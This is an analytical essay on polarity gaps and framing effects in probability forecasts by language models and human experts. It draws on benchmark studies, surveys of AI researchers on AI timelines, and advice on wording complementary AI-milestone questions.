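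Paleka and colleagues also tried to force consistency with ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a model's forecasts for a question and its negation and replaces them with probabilities that sum to one. Forecasts of 0.60 for the event and 0.50 for its negation become about 0.55 and 0.45. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds, feeding the corrected forecasts from each round into the next. Violations of the negation rule fell with each round, but accuracy did not reliably improve, and neither did consistency on rules the procedure did not target. This fits the earlier algebra, in which balancing the two forecasts does not correct any misjudgement of the event itself.

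All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates don't indicate how often current models fail. The tests below are newer but less like forecasting, because they used invented scenarios, documents and logic puzzles.

### The direction of the gap in newer models

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured the gap with its sign. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, projects, health and similar subjects, and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. A typical pair was that a person "passes the exam" or "does not pass the exam". They asked most questions ten times. Their measure, which they call Skew, is

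Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. Rearranged, it is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it is the polarity gap in percentage points.

Fourteen models had positive gaps, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 10.0. Two of Anthropic's models had negative gaps, −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model averages varied much less between languages than between models. The gap disappeared when a scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, so the error arose when the models had to estimate a probability themselves.

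Cho and Koshiyama call positive gaps optimism and negative gaps pessimism, but the measure doesn't support those names, because a model whose answers are optimistic but consistent has a gap of zero. Their opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. By their formula, its Skew is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which would count as pessimism, although both answers favour the startup.

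The separate averages for GPT-5.4-mini support the same point. The model gave success an average probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%. The second answer implies a 44.2% chance of success, 13.1 points below the first. The two estimates of success average about 51%, which shows little sign of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama describe this model as inflating both answers rather than favouring good outcomes. A lean towards whichever outcome the question names fits the result better than optimism does.

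Overlooking the word "not" is unlikely to explain the large gap. A model that did so would give the same probability under both wordings, so its two answers would sum to 140% for a success it considered 70% likely and 60% for one it considered 30% likely. The gap would therefore vary widely between scenarios. For GPT-5.4-mini, its standard deviation across items was only 8.8 points, so the model seems to have added a fairly steady amount to the sum of its two answers.

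The direction of the gap may depend on a model's post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this stage. The gap fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. The comparison is less reliable for the two largest Llama models, because their earlier versions gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time. If post-training sets the direction, a developer's next model could have a gap in the opposite direction, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the models tested here.

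Other results suggest that some recent models have almost no gap. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills compared GPT-5 with human judges and found that the model's probabilities for complementary events summed almost exactly to one, according to Li, He and Li (2026) in *Beyond Calibration*. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* that the study used a single fixed prompt format. Its finding doesn't contradict Cho and Koshiyama's, because GPT-5 was not among their 16 models, but the GPT-5 result is a reason not to treat a 10-point gap as typical of all OpenAI models.

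### Two probabilities from one model

Researchers can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number or by measuring how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with publicly available weights. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

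The researchers asked questions about documents. In most questions, a model read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. In the rest, it read a medical research question with supporting text and judged whether the answer was affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For each of the three possible labels, the researchers asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. This produced 480 negation pairs.

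Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so a coherent model must give an average probability of 1/3 to statements that a label applies and 2/3 to statements that it doesn't. The researchers could therefore measure the model's bias under each wording separately, which forecasting data rarely allow.

| Source of the probability | Average polarity gap | Excess on "the label is X" | Excess on "the label is not X" |
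|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.054 | +0.047 | +0.007 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, number it writes | +0.054 | +0.009 | +0.046 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, likelihood of starting with "yes" | −0.264 | −0.095 | −0.169 |

The same Qwen model leans towards Yes when it writes a number and strongly towards No when researchers read the probability from its first word. With the first-word method, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. A report that a model "leans towards No" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the probability. Published forecasts from language models normally use written numbers, so the second row is more relevant.

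Jev and Qwen's written probabilities have the same average gap, but Jev assigns too much probability to statements that a label applies, while Qwen's excess is mostly on the negated statements. The earlier algebra assumed that a lean is equally strong under both wordings, which was not the case here. Averaging the two implied probabilities would therefore leave Jev's estimates about 2 points too high and Qwen's about 2 points too low.

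The word "not" was not the main cause of the gap in Qwen's first-word probabilities. When the researchers described the absence of a label without that word, by asking whether one of the other two labels applied, the gap was −0.327, further from zero than with "not". Replacing "will not reach 80%" with "will stay below 80%" might therefore leave a model's gap in place, whatever its effect on human readers.

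Jev's gap averaged 0.13 when it gave the first statement a probability between 30% and 70%, but only 0.01 when it gave less than 10% or more than 90%. If the same were true of forecasts, wording would matter most for milestones with probabilities near 50%.

Random variation explains little of Jev's average violation of 0.064, since the variation in its answers to repeated questions would produce an average of only 0.013. But part of the violation may be sensitivity to wording of any kind, as with o1-mini. Li and colleagues did not include ordinary paraphrases, but Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions of a label's absence, one with "not" and one without, differed by 0.060 on average.

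### One-word answers

Two other studies had models answer Yes or No instead of giving a probability. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The models first chose between two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void, and then answered the same question in yes/no form. In English, every model answered No 31% to 203% more often than it had chosen the second option. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times but answered No 2,145 times. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

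Braun also asked models whether they disagreed that the first option was right. Four of the five again answered "No" more often than they had chosen the second option, and he concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no" regardless of what it meant.

The comparison for the "disagree" question is doubtful, however. Answering No to that question means the first option is right, so a consistent model should answer No as often as it originally chose the first option. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times but answered No only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell well short.

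"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposites, so a model's shares of Yes answers to the two questions should sum to 100%. Calculated from Braun's English counts, they sum to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, said Yes to agreeing 38% of the time and Yes to disagreeing 92% of the time. On this comparison, those four models lean towards Yes. But the word "disagree" may itself affect the answers, as "forbid" does for people, so the data are weak evidence for a general lean in either direction. Part of the difference between the two-option and yes/no results could also come from a preference for whichever option the two-option question listed first.

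Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models many puzzles in which the right answer follows from the premises. For example, a model might read that a man must be at a party and then be asked whether he is probably there. The puzzles came in forms where the right answer was Yes and forms where it was No. The researchers measured the lean toward Yes as accuracy on the Yes forms minus accuracy on the No forms, so a model that always says Yes scores +1 and one that always says No scores −1.

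By the published figures, 15 models leaned towards Yes and 14 towards No. Two small models had the most extreme scores, +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 and −0.66 for a small Gemma 4. The nine models that did better than chance on both kinds of puzzle scored between −0.32 and +0.10. The lean also appeared in puzzles whose questions contained no negation, so difficulty with negative words can't be the whole cause.

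The choice of negative wording still made a large difference. The models averaged 52.3% accuracy when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 33.6% when the wording was "not correct" or "not valid". With that change, Claude Sonnet 4.6's Yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%, and its accuracy fell by 61 points. A likely reason is that "Is it not correct that he will be there?" can sound like a request for agreement, so that Yes means he will be there. The model may have handled the logic correctly but answered this other reading of the question. "Will AI not reach 80%?" has the same ambiguity, which alone could produce a large gap in an experiment that used it.

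### From classification and logic to forecasts

A model's lean toward Yes or No in one-word answers can't be converted into a polarity gap. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.52 to an event and 0.52 to its negation. If it answers Yes whenever a probability is above one half, it answers Yes to both questions and looks inconsistent, although its gap is only 0.04. Under the same rule, a model with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 answers Yes and then No, which looks consistent even though its gap is larger, at 0.20.

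The tasks also differ in what a model has to do. Braun's tests supply the text to be classified, and the premises of the logic puzzles settle the answer. A forecaster has to find evidence about something that hasn't happened and weigh reasons on both sides. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt told the models to consider reasons for and against their estimates, which might reduce any neglect of the outcome that the question doesn't name. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their results may exaggerate the leans of models that normally reason before answering.

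Three of Cho and Koshiyama's 16 models also took Hasan and colleagues' test, and all three leaned in opposite directions on the two tasks.

| Model | Probabilities for invented scenarios: polarity gap | Logic puzzles: lean towards Yes (+) or No (−) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 points | −0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 points | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 points | +0.10 |

Three models are too few to show that the leans are usually opposed, but they show that a model's lean on one task does not reliably predict its lean on another. Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios are closer to forecasting, because the model has to give a probability for an uncertain outcome. But the scenarios are invented and a few sentences long, whereas a milestone question has resolution criteria, a date and a public record that a model can search. An organisation would have to test its model on AI milestone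 questions to find out whether the model has a polarity gap on them.

Hill and Roberts's respondents leaned fairly consistently towards affirming a claim, but models lean towards affirming or denying it depending on the developer, the task and the method of reading the probability. A gap between a model's forecasts for a question and its negation is therefore poor evidence that a panel of experts would show one too.

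## Framing effects found in surveys about AI milestones

Experts may not show the same polarity gap as a language model, so the best evidence would come from an experiment on experts. No published study yet seems to have randomly asked some people whether AI will reach a milestone and others whether it will fail to reach it. But survey organisations have tried other wording changes, some of which moved forecasts by decades.

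### Surveys that name only the event

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it often gives random groups of respondents different versions of a question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes three versions of a question about catastrophe. One asks for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another names a more specific cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and the third adds a 100-year limit. The median answers in 2023 were 5% or 10%, and AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust across the versions.

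All three versions of the question name the catastrophe, though, and none asks for the probability that humanity will avoid it. A bias towards the named outcome would raise all three answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out such a bias. If another random group had been asked for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and had given a median of 98%, the implied chance of catastrophe would have been 2% instead of 5%.

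Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first version of the question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 disagreed far more, with the middle 90% of their answers between 0% and 70%. But Kauk gave every model the same English prompt, so the models' answers would still be close together if they all shared a bias.

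The models may also have seen the researchers' answers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published polls. A model that has memorized a figure of 5% for the event can subtract it from 100%, so it might look coherent on this question but still have a gap on an unfamiliar milestone. Kauk suggests varying the wording in later work. Adding a negated version would take little extra work, since the whole study took 3,330 requests on a single day.

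### Asking for a probability or for a year

AI Impacts has experimentally tested a different wording choice, between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framing. The fullest results are from 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly assigned each researcher to one framing for the whole questionnaire.

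One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers in the fixed-years half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw medians:

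| Fixed-probabilities half | Median | Fixed-years half | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The half of respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance after 20 years, and the half given fixed years reached it after 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 and 34 years, again a twofold difference. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely changed the aggregate results, so the curve fitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

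The difference also appears for single occupations. Half of the fixed-years respondents gave a chance of 50% or less that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among the fixed-probabilities respondents, about 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date when the chance would reach 50%.

The 17-year gap between the two framings is larger than the 13-year shift that made news that year, when Grace and colleagues' combined estimate for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The shift is still evidence that expectations changed, because both surveys used both framings. Even the 2023 respondents given the fixed-years framing expected the milestone in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

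The effect had appeared in both earlier surveys. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that experts and Mechanical Turk workers gave later dates under fixed-years framing, both in the 2016 survey and in preparation for it. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and says it has not seen the bias elsewhere.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The article gives no separate results for the two framings, so it doesn't show whether the difference recurred.

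### What the later dates imply about acquiescence

A fixed-years question, such as "What is the chance of this within 20 years?", resembles the yes/no questions in the running example because it names an event and a deadline. A person who leans towards affirming it should give too high a probability, which implies too early a date. But the half of respondents who were asked fixed-years questions gave later dates than the other half. This may mean that AI researchers hardly acquiesce, or that a stronger effect pushes their answers the other way.

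This argument wrongly treats the fixed-probabilities answers as a neutral standard. Asking how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90% assumes that it eventually will. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that machines will never do every task has no correct year to enter. She may enter one anyway to be helpful, which would make her forecast more confident than she is.

Let p be the probability that the median researcher would give to high-level machine intelligence within 20 years if wording had no effect. Let b be the lean towards the event in the fixed-years question, and q the corresponding push towards the event in the fixed-probabilities question. The two medians then give

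p + b = 0.30 and p + q = 0.50, so q − b = 0.20

Any value of b fits these equations if q is 20 points larger:

| Lean in the fixed-years question (b) | Probability without wording effects (p) | Push in the fixed-probabilities question (q) |
|---|---|---|
| +7 points | 23% | +27 points |
| 0 | 30% | +20 points |
| −10 points | 40% | +10 points |

The top row uses about the average bias that Hill and Roberts found among Americans, and in the bottom row, researchers neglect the reasons for an event they know little about. The experiment therefore shows only that if researchers do lean towards affirming "within 20 years", the other framing pushes them towards an early date even more strongly. It can't show that acquiescence is small.

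Some respondents seem to have resisted the presupposition that the event would happen. In the fixed-probabilities half, the mean answer for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. At least one person must have entered an enormous number, and the simplest explanation is that they meant "never". Most people entered ordinary numbers, either because they expected the event or because they went along with the question. AI Impacts could find out which by adding a "never" box for a random half of the fixed-probabilities group. If presupposition explains the effect, the median for a 50% chance should move from 20 years towards 40.

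The dates in the fixed-years questions may also matter. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might infer that the survey team considers 40 years a reasonable wait, and so leave some probability for the later dates. A general tendency to give answers closer to 50% explains less. It would have raised the fixed-years answers at the early dates, but the half of respondents who got those questions gave only a 10% chance within ten years, while the other half reached 10% after five.

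A test of polarity would have to use a single framing. AI Impacts could ask some of its fixed-years respondents for the chance that machines will still be unable to do every task in 20 years. The median answer for the event is 30%, so a coherent panel would answer 70%. An answer of 80% would mean a polarity gap of 0.10 and, if the lean is the same under both wordings, a lean of 5 points.

The existing sample may be large enough to give a fair chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points between two halves of the fixed-years group. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the questions on high-level machine intelligence, so each half would have about 430 people. The middle 70% of the 20-year answers ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 33 points. The standard error of the gap between the two means would then be about 33 × √(2/430), or 2.3 points.

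Fixed-probabilities questions can be negated too. Asking when there will be a 10% chance that machines still can't do every task is equivalent to asking when there will be a 90% chance that they can. The median answer to the second question was 50 years. If the median answer to the first were 80 years, the negative wording would have raised the median by 30 years.

Grace and colleagues give the two framings equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Unlike balancing a question about an event with its negation, this may not cancel a bias, because both framings could err in the same direction. If both give estimates that are too high, their average will be too high as well.

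### All tasks and all occupations

A larger difference in the same surveys comes from the description of the milestone. Some researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence, which is about tasks. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The years in which the combined forecasts reach 50% are decades apart:

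| Survey year | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The raw answers from 2023 are just as far apart. Researchers' median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. On that reading, the answers contradict each other and the difference is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues were surprised by the result and don't know what explains it. Portfolio reports that the researchers still didn't know the cause as of the latest survey.

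The questions about tasks and those about occupations also differed in more than one word. Only the task questions asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation questions, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In earlier trials of the questionnaire, AI Impacts also saw signs that people might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". There were also signs that they might answer about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible.

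It is also reasonable to think that the task and occupation milestones are different events. A person might believe that a machine could do each task a head teacher does in a week, but could not decide which of them to do on a difficult day. She would then give different dates for tasks and occupations without contradicting herself.

Polarity is unlikely to explain the 28-point difference. Both questions ask when machines will succeed, so an equal lean towards the named event would raise both answers and leave the difference unchanged. The difference is evidence that descriptions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that reversing a question would have a similarly large effect, because a question and its reverse share the same definition.

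The preceding questions could still have some of the effect of a negated one. A researcher who has just named the job she expects to be hardest to automate has a reason to think "not yet", and under support theory that should make "not yet" seem more likely to her. AI Impacts could test this by dropping the earlier questions for a random half of the occupations group and giving everyone the same instruction about scientific activity. If the 50% date moved most of the way from 2116 to 2047, the definitions would matter little. If it stayed near 2116, the definitions, or at least readers' understanding of them, would probably be the main cause of the gap.

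Quoting only one of the dates gives readers a very different forecast depending on which is chosen. Adamczewski found that people report the result for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. He recommends combining them, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 using his preferred method. That is a sensible summary if both questions are imperfect attempts to ask about one event, but if they are about two different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

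### Three scenarios for 2030

Critics also objected to the options offered in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and successful forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the survey on 10 November 2025. One question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress scenarios for the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, the experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, leaving 49% for moderate.

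A few days later, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and makes three-minute songs that listeners can't distinguish in quality from a major label's releases. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. The instructions asked what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and required it to be about as reliable as a professional and no more expensive.

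Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with roughly human abilities in every area. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which progress more or less stops or continues only in small steps. As evidence that the lowest scenario assumed too much progress, she noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. But the robot in the slow scenario is much less capable than that, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

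Her concern was anchoring, in which a number or description that people see first pulls their later judgments towards it. A respondent who expects little progress has to read three descriptions of substantial achievements and then put their expectations under "slow". They may come to see those achievements as the minimum that could happen.

Benjamin Tereick, who replied first, disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute. He pointed out that the question asked for the best match, so panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Several other questions in the survey allowed answers that implied very little progress, and he argued that a strong framing effect in the scenarios should have made the scenario answers inconsistent with those. He also argued that if the panel had thought the slow scenario wildly ambitious, it would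 have given it much more than 28%. Most of the abilities in that scenario seemed to him close to what AI could already do.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, made similar points in a personal capacity. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived by late 2025. He said a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. The institute had also tried versions with a section on current abilities. He accepted that framing always has some influence and promised to include the words "best matching" when reporting the results. Tereick also granted that, in hindsight, the question might have offered an option for progress short of all three scenarios.

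Bouchard's best answer was about the 28%. She wrote that if the panel had given the slow scenario 95%, a defender could have said that respondents had seen through the framing. If a high share and a low share both count as proof that the wording did no harm, the share can't show whether it did. She compared this to judging a drug without a control group.

A respondent inclined to split their answer equally among three scenarios would give the slow scenario 33%, which looks like limited support. If the survey added a fourth scenario, "little or no progress since 2025", the same respondent would give the two slowest scenarios 50% between them.

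But Bouchard did not show that the panel behaved like this. Nobody in the exchange showed a mismatch between the scenario answers and the answers to the other questions, which she found hard to compare one for one. It is also unclear which way the missing option would push the results. Without it, people might anchor on the slow scenario, forget that less could happen, and so forecast too much progress. Or the slow scenario could get a larger share than its description alone would justify, because it also includes every outcome below it.

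A split ballot could settle whether leaving out the fourth scenario affected the answers. Half of the panel would see the original three scenarios and half would see all four. If the wording has no effect, the bottom two options in the four-scenario group should together receive about 28%, with moderate and rapid staying near 49% and 23%. If the bottom two received 45% and rapid fell to 15%, the omission would have had a large effect. Murphy wrote that the panel would include framing tests and that the institute would publish more about them. There seem to be no published results on polarity yet.

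The missing option involves polarity because it is the negative answer, "AI did not reach this". All three scenarios describe things that AI has achieved, so a panelist who doubts even the slow scenario has no option that matches her view. Another pair of questions would test the disputed point directly. Some panelists would give the probability that AI will at least match the slow scenario by the end of 2030, and others the probability that it will fall short. Averages of 80% and 30% would sum to 110%, showing a polarity gap of 0.10 whatever the outcome.

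### Shares of a panel and probabilities

Bouchard found a separate error in how the institute reported the scenario question. Panelists had predicted shares of a future vote, but the report presented these as probabilities, and a post by the institute said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share and a probability can differ even for a perfectly coherent forecaster. Suppose she gives rapid progress a probability r. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects a share c to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share that she should expect is

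r·a + (1 − r)·c

With r = 0.20, a = 0.80 and c = 0.10, the result is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. She would enter 24% for an outcome she considers 20% likely. The two numbers are guaranteed to match only if the future panel is unanimous and right, with a = 1 and c = 0.

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Bouchard imagined a forecaster who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological revolution and a 49% chance of no progress. The share of people who choose "rapid" will then be either 100% or 0%, and Bouchard asked whether the forecaster should enter 100% or 51%. The best answer is 51% if the institute penalises squared error and 100% if it penalises absolute error.

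This example is also the best case for the institute's approach. Murphy explained that asking about a future vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasts of something that has no official measurement. If forecasts are scored by squared error and the panel can recognise what happened, the predicted share of the vote should be close to the probability of the event. But panelists had to understand this partway through a long questionnaire, and one of them admitted in the discussion that he had misread the question.

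By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another forum user, titotal, with much of the work of persuading the institute. The correction fixed the description of the results, but it couldn't identify which respondents had answered the intended question or recover their probabilities.

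The same mistake would spoil a test of polarity. If one group predicted the share of a panel that would choose "rapid", and another gave the probability that progress would not be rapid, the answers could sum to more or less than one even if the forecasters were coherent. The forecaster above would answer 24% and 80%, which sum to 1.04 and give a false gap of 0.04.

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. This format doesn't need a "slow" option, but asking for a year assumes that the scenario will eventually arrive.

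### Percentages and odds

The largest effect in this literature comes from a survey of the public that the institute published in 2023, which asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Bouchard reports that people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5% (1 in 20), while those who answered in the form "1 in X" after reading examples of unlikely events gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

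Besides using a different answer format, one version gave example probabilities, including, according to AI Impacts, a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This may have led respondents to answer on a similar scale, and their median answer made extinction fifty times less likely than death by lightning. People who saw only a percentage box had no such examples and may have used 5% to mean "unlikely". No version combined percentages with the examples, so the results cannot show how much of the effect came from each change.

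AI Impacts doubts that asking for percentages inflates tiny probabilities much in its own surveys. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny chances. AI Impacts adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines give similar or slightly higher figures than those who have not. If a few examples of rare events were enough to correct a mistaken 5%, studying the subject should have corrected it already.

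The argument about whole numbers is good against rounding but weaker against anchoring, since someone with no clear estimate who wants a "small" percentage could easily choose 5. The comparison with better-informed researchers is stronger evidence, although people who worry about AI are more likely to have thought about it, which could hide a fall in their estimates.

AI researchers work with small probabilities more often than most people do, so they should probably show a smaller effect than the public. We can only guess how much smaller, because AI Impacts knows of just one observation of the effect, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. The agreement among AI Impacts' three versions doesn't help us estimate it, since all three ask for a percentage. Even if experts gave lower figures as odds, those figures wouldn't necessarily be better, because the lightning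 example could make estimates too low and an empty percentage box could leave them too high.

In his exchange with Bouchard, Murphy described the result as a problem with measuring very small probabilities rather than a framing effect in the usual sense. The distinction matters for polarity because a change of format can look like a polarity gap if the two questions in a pair use different formats. Suppose one group gives extinction a median probability of 1 in 15 million and another gives survival a median of 95%, which implies a 5% chance of extinction. The two estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, but the medians sum to about 0.95, so g is only −0.05. Paleka and colleagues' measure V is about 0.051 for this pair, some 20 times its value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.45, which also sum to 0.95.

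Using odds in both versions would also be awkward. A "1 in X" format suits the question about extinction but not its negation, because few people think of survival as "14,999,999 in 15 million", the complement of "1 in 15 million". A polarity test on a rare event would therefore do better with percentages that allow several decimal places, and with the same examples, or none, in both versions.

Forecasts of most AI capability milestones are less prone to this problem. A forecaster who thinks an AI is about as likely as not to score 80% on Humanity's Last Exam can write "50%" or "1 in 2", and a reminder of the odds of being struck by lightning gives her little reason to change her answer to one in a million.

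## How to balance the wording of milestone questions

A polarity gap is evidence about forecasters only if the two questions are exact complements, so that one must resolve Yes and the other No. A writer who reverses a question's title without rethinking its resolution criteria can unknowingly break this condition. Careless criteria are common even in single questions. Paleka and colleagues collected more than 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and only 242 passed an automatic check of their wording, including whether the title matched the criteria and whether the criteria were precise.

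### Pairs that are not complements

Many prediction markets have a default answer. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam?* resolves Yes if Scale AI's official leaderboard lists such a score by 30 June 2026, and No otherwise. That works for a single question, but a writer might add the reverse question, "Will every Claude model stay below 55%?", which resolves Yes if the leaderboard shows this and No otherwise. If the leaderboard then went offline before the deadline, both questions would resolve No.

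A coherent forecaster would then have a negative gap. If she thinks the source has a 5% chance of disappearing and the milestone has a 60% chance if it doesn't, she should give 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 to the event and 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 to its negation. These sum to 0.95 rather than 1 because the question writer didn't cover the case where the source disappears.

Sources do change. For example, Artificial Analysis has the exam on its legacy list, and Scale AI says on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page that it moved its older leaderboard to a "Legacy" section in April 2025. Sources can also differ between questions. The contract that Octagon AI summarises and Accrue's contract rely on different websites, so two questions with nearly the same title could resolve differently.

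The simplest fix is to give the questions opposite default answers. If nobody has published a score of 80% by the deadline, for whatever reason, "reaches 80%" resolves No and "stays below 80%" resolves Yes. The drawback is that forecasters then have to predict whether developers will keep publishing scores, as well as how good their models will be.

The main alternative is to cancel both questions. One Manifold question about the year someone will win a large AI prize resolves "Not Applicable" if nobody has won by 2041. Under such a rule, the organiser should tell forecasters to assume that the question won't be cancelled. The forecaster above would then answer 0.60 and 0.40. Another Manifold question on the same prize accepts a score on "an officially designated successor" to the test. This avoids cancellation, but a successor may be much harder, since organisers tend to replace tests that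 models have nearly solved.

Conflicting results can make both questions resolve Yes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules an AI system must work out by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets every model carry forward notes it selects. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

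Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores from credible sources. OpenAI's launch announcement gave 99.9%, while the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, gave 62.7%. The first score would have justified a Yes to whether any model would reach 80% by the end of September, and the second would have justified a Yes to whether every model would stay below 80%. A threshold of 50% would have caused no dispute, because both scores are above it.

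Question writers had some warning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* stated that its criteria didn't settle whether a result with somebody else's harness would count. Its creator was inclined to exclude such results but asked traders for suggestions.

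A default answer helps when evidence is missing but not when it conflicts. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves Yes if the benchmark's creators find that a model has matched the human baseline, and otherwise No. Traders argued about what the baseline was. ARC Prize then changed it from the second-best human player on each level to the median player. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, had used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. A trader could cite that result to argue for Yes, or the 62.7% to argue for No.

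The same change affected Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* after trading had begun. Its author would have preferred the original scoring rules, but nobody could calculate scores under them because ARC Prize doesn't publish its results on the private games. The effect was only about half a percentage point, but that could decide a close question.

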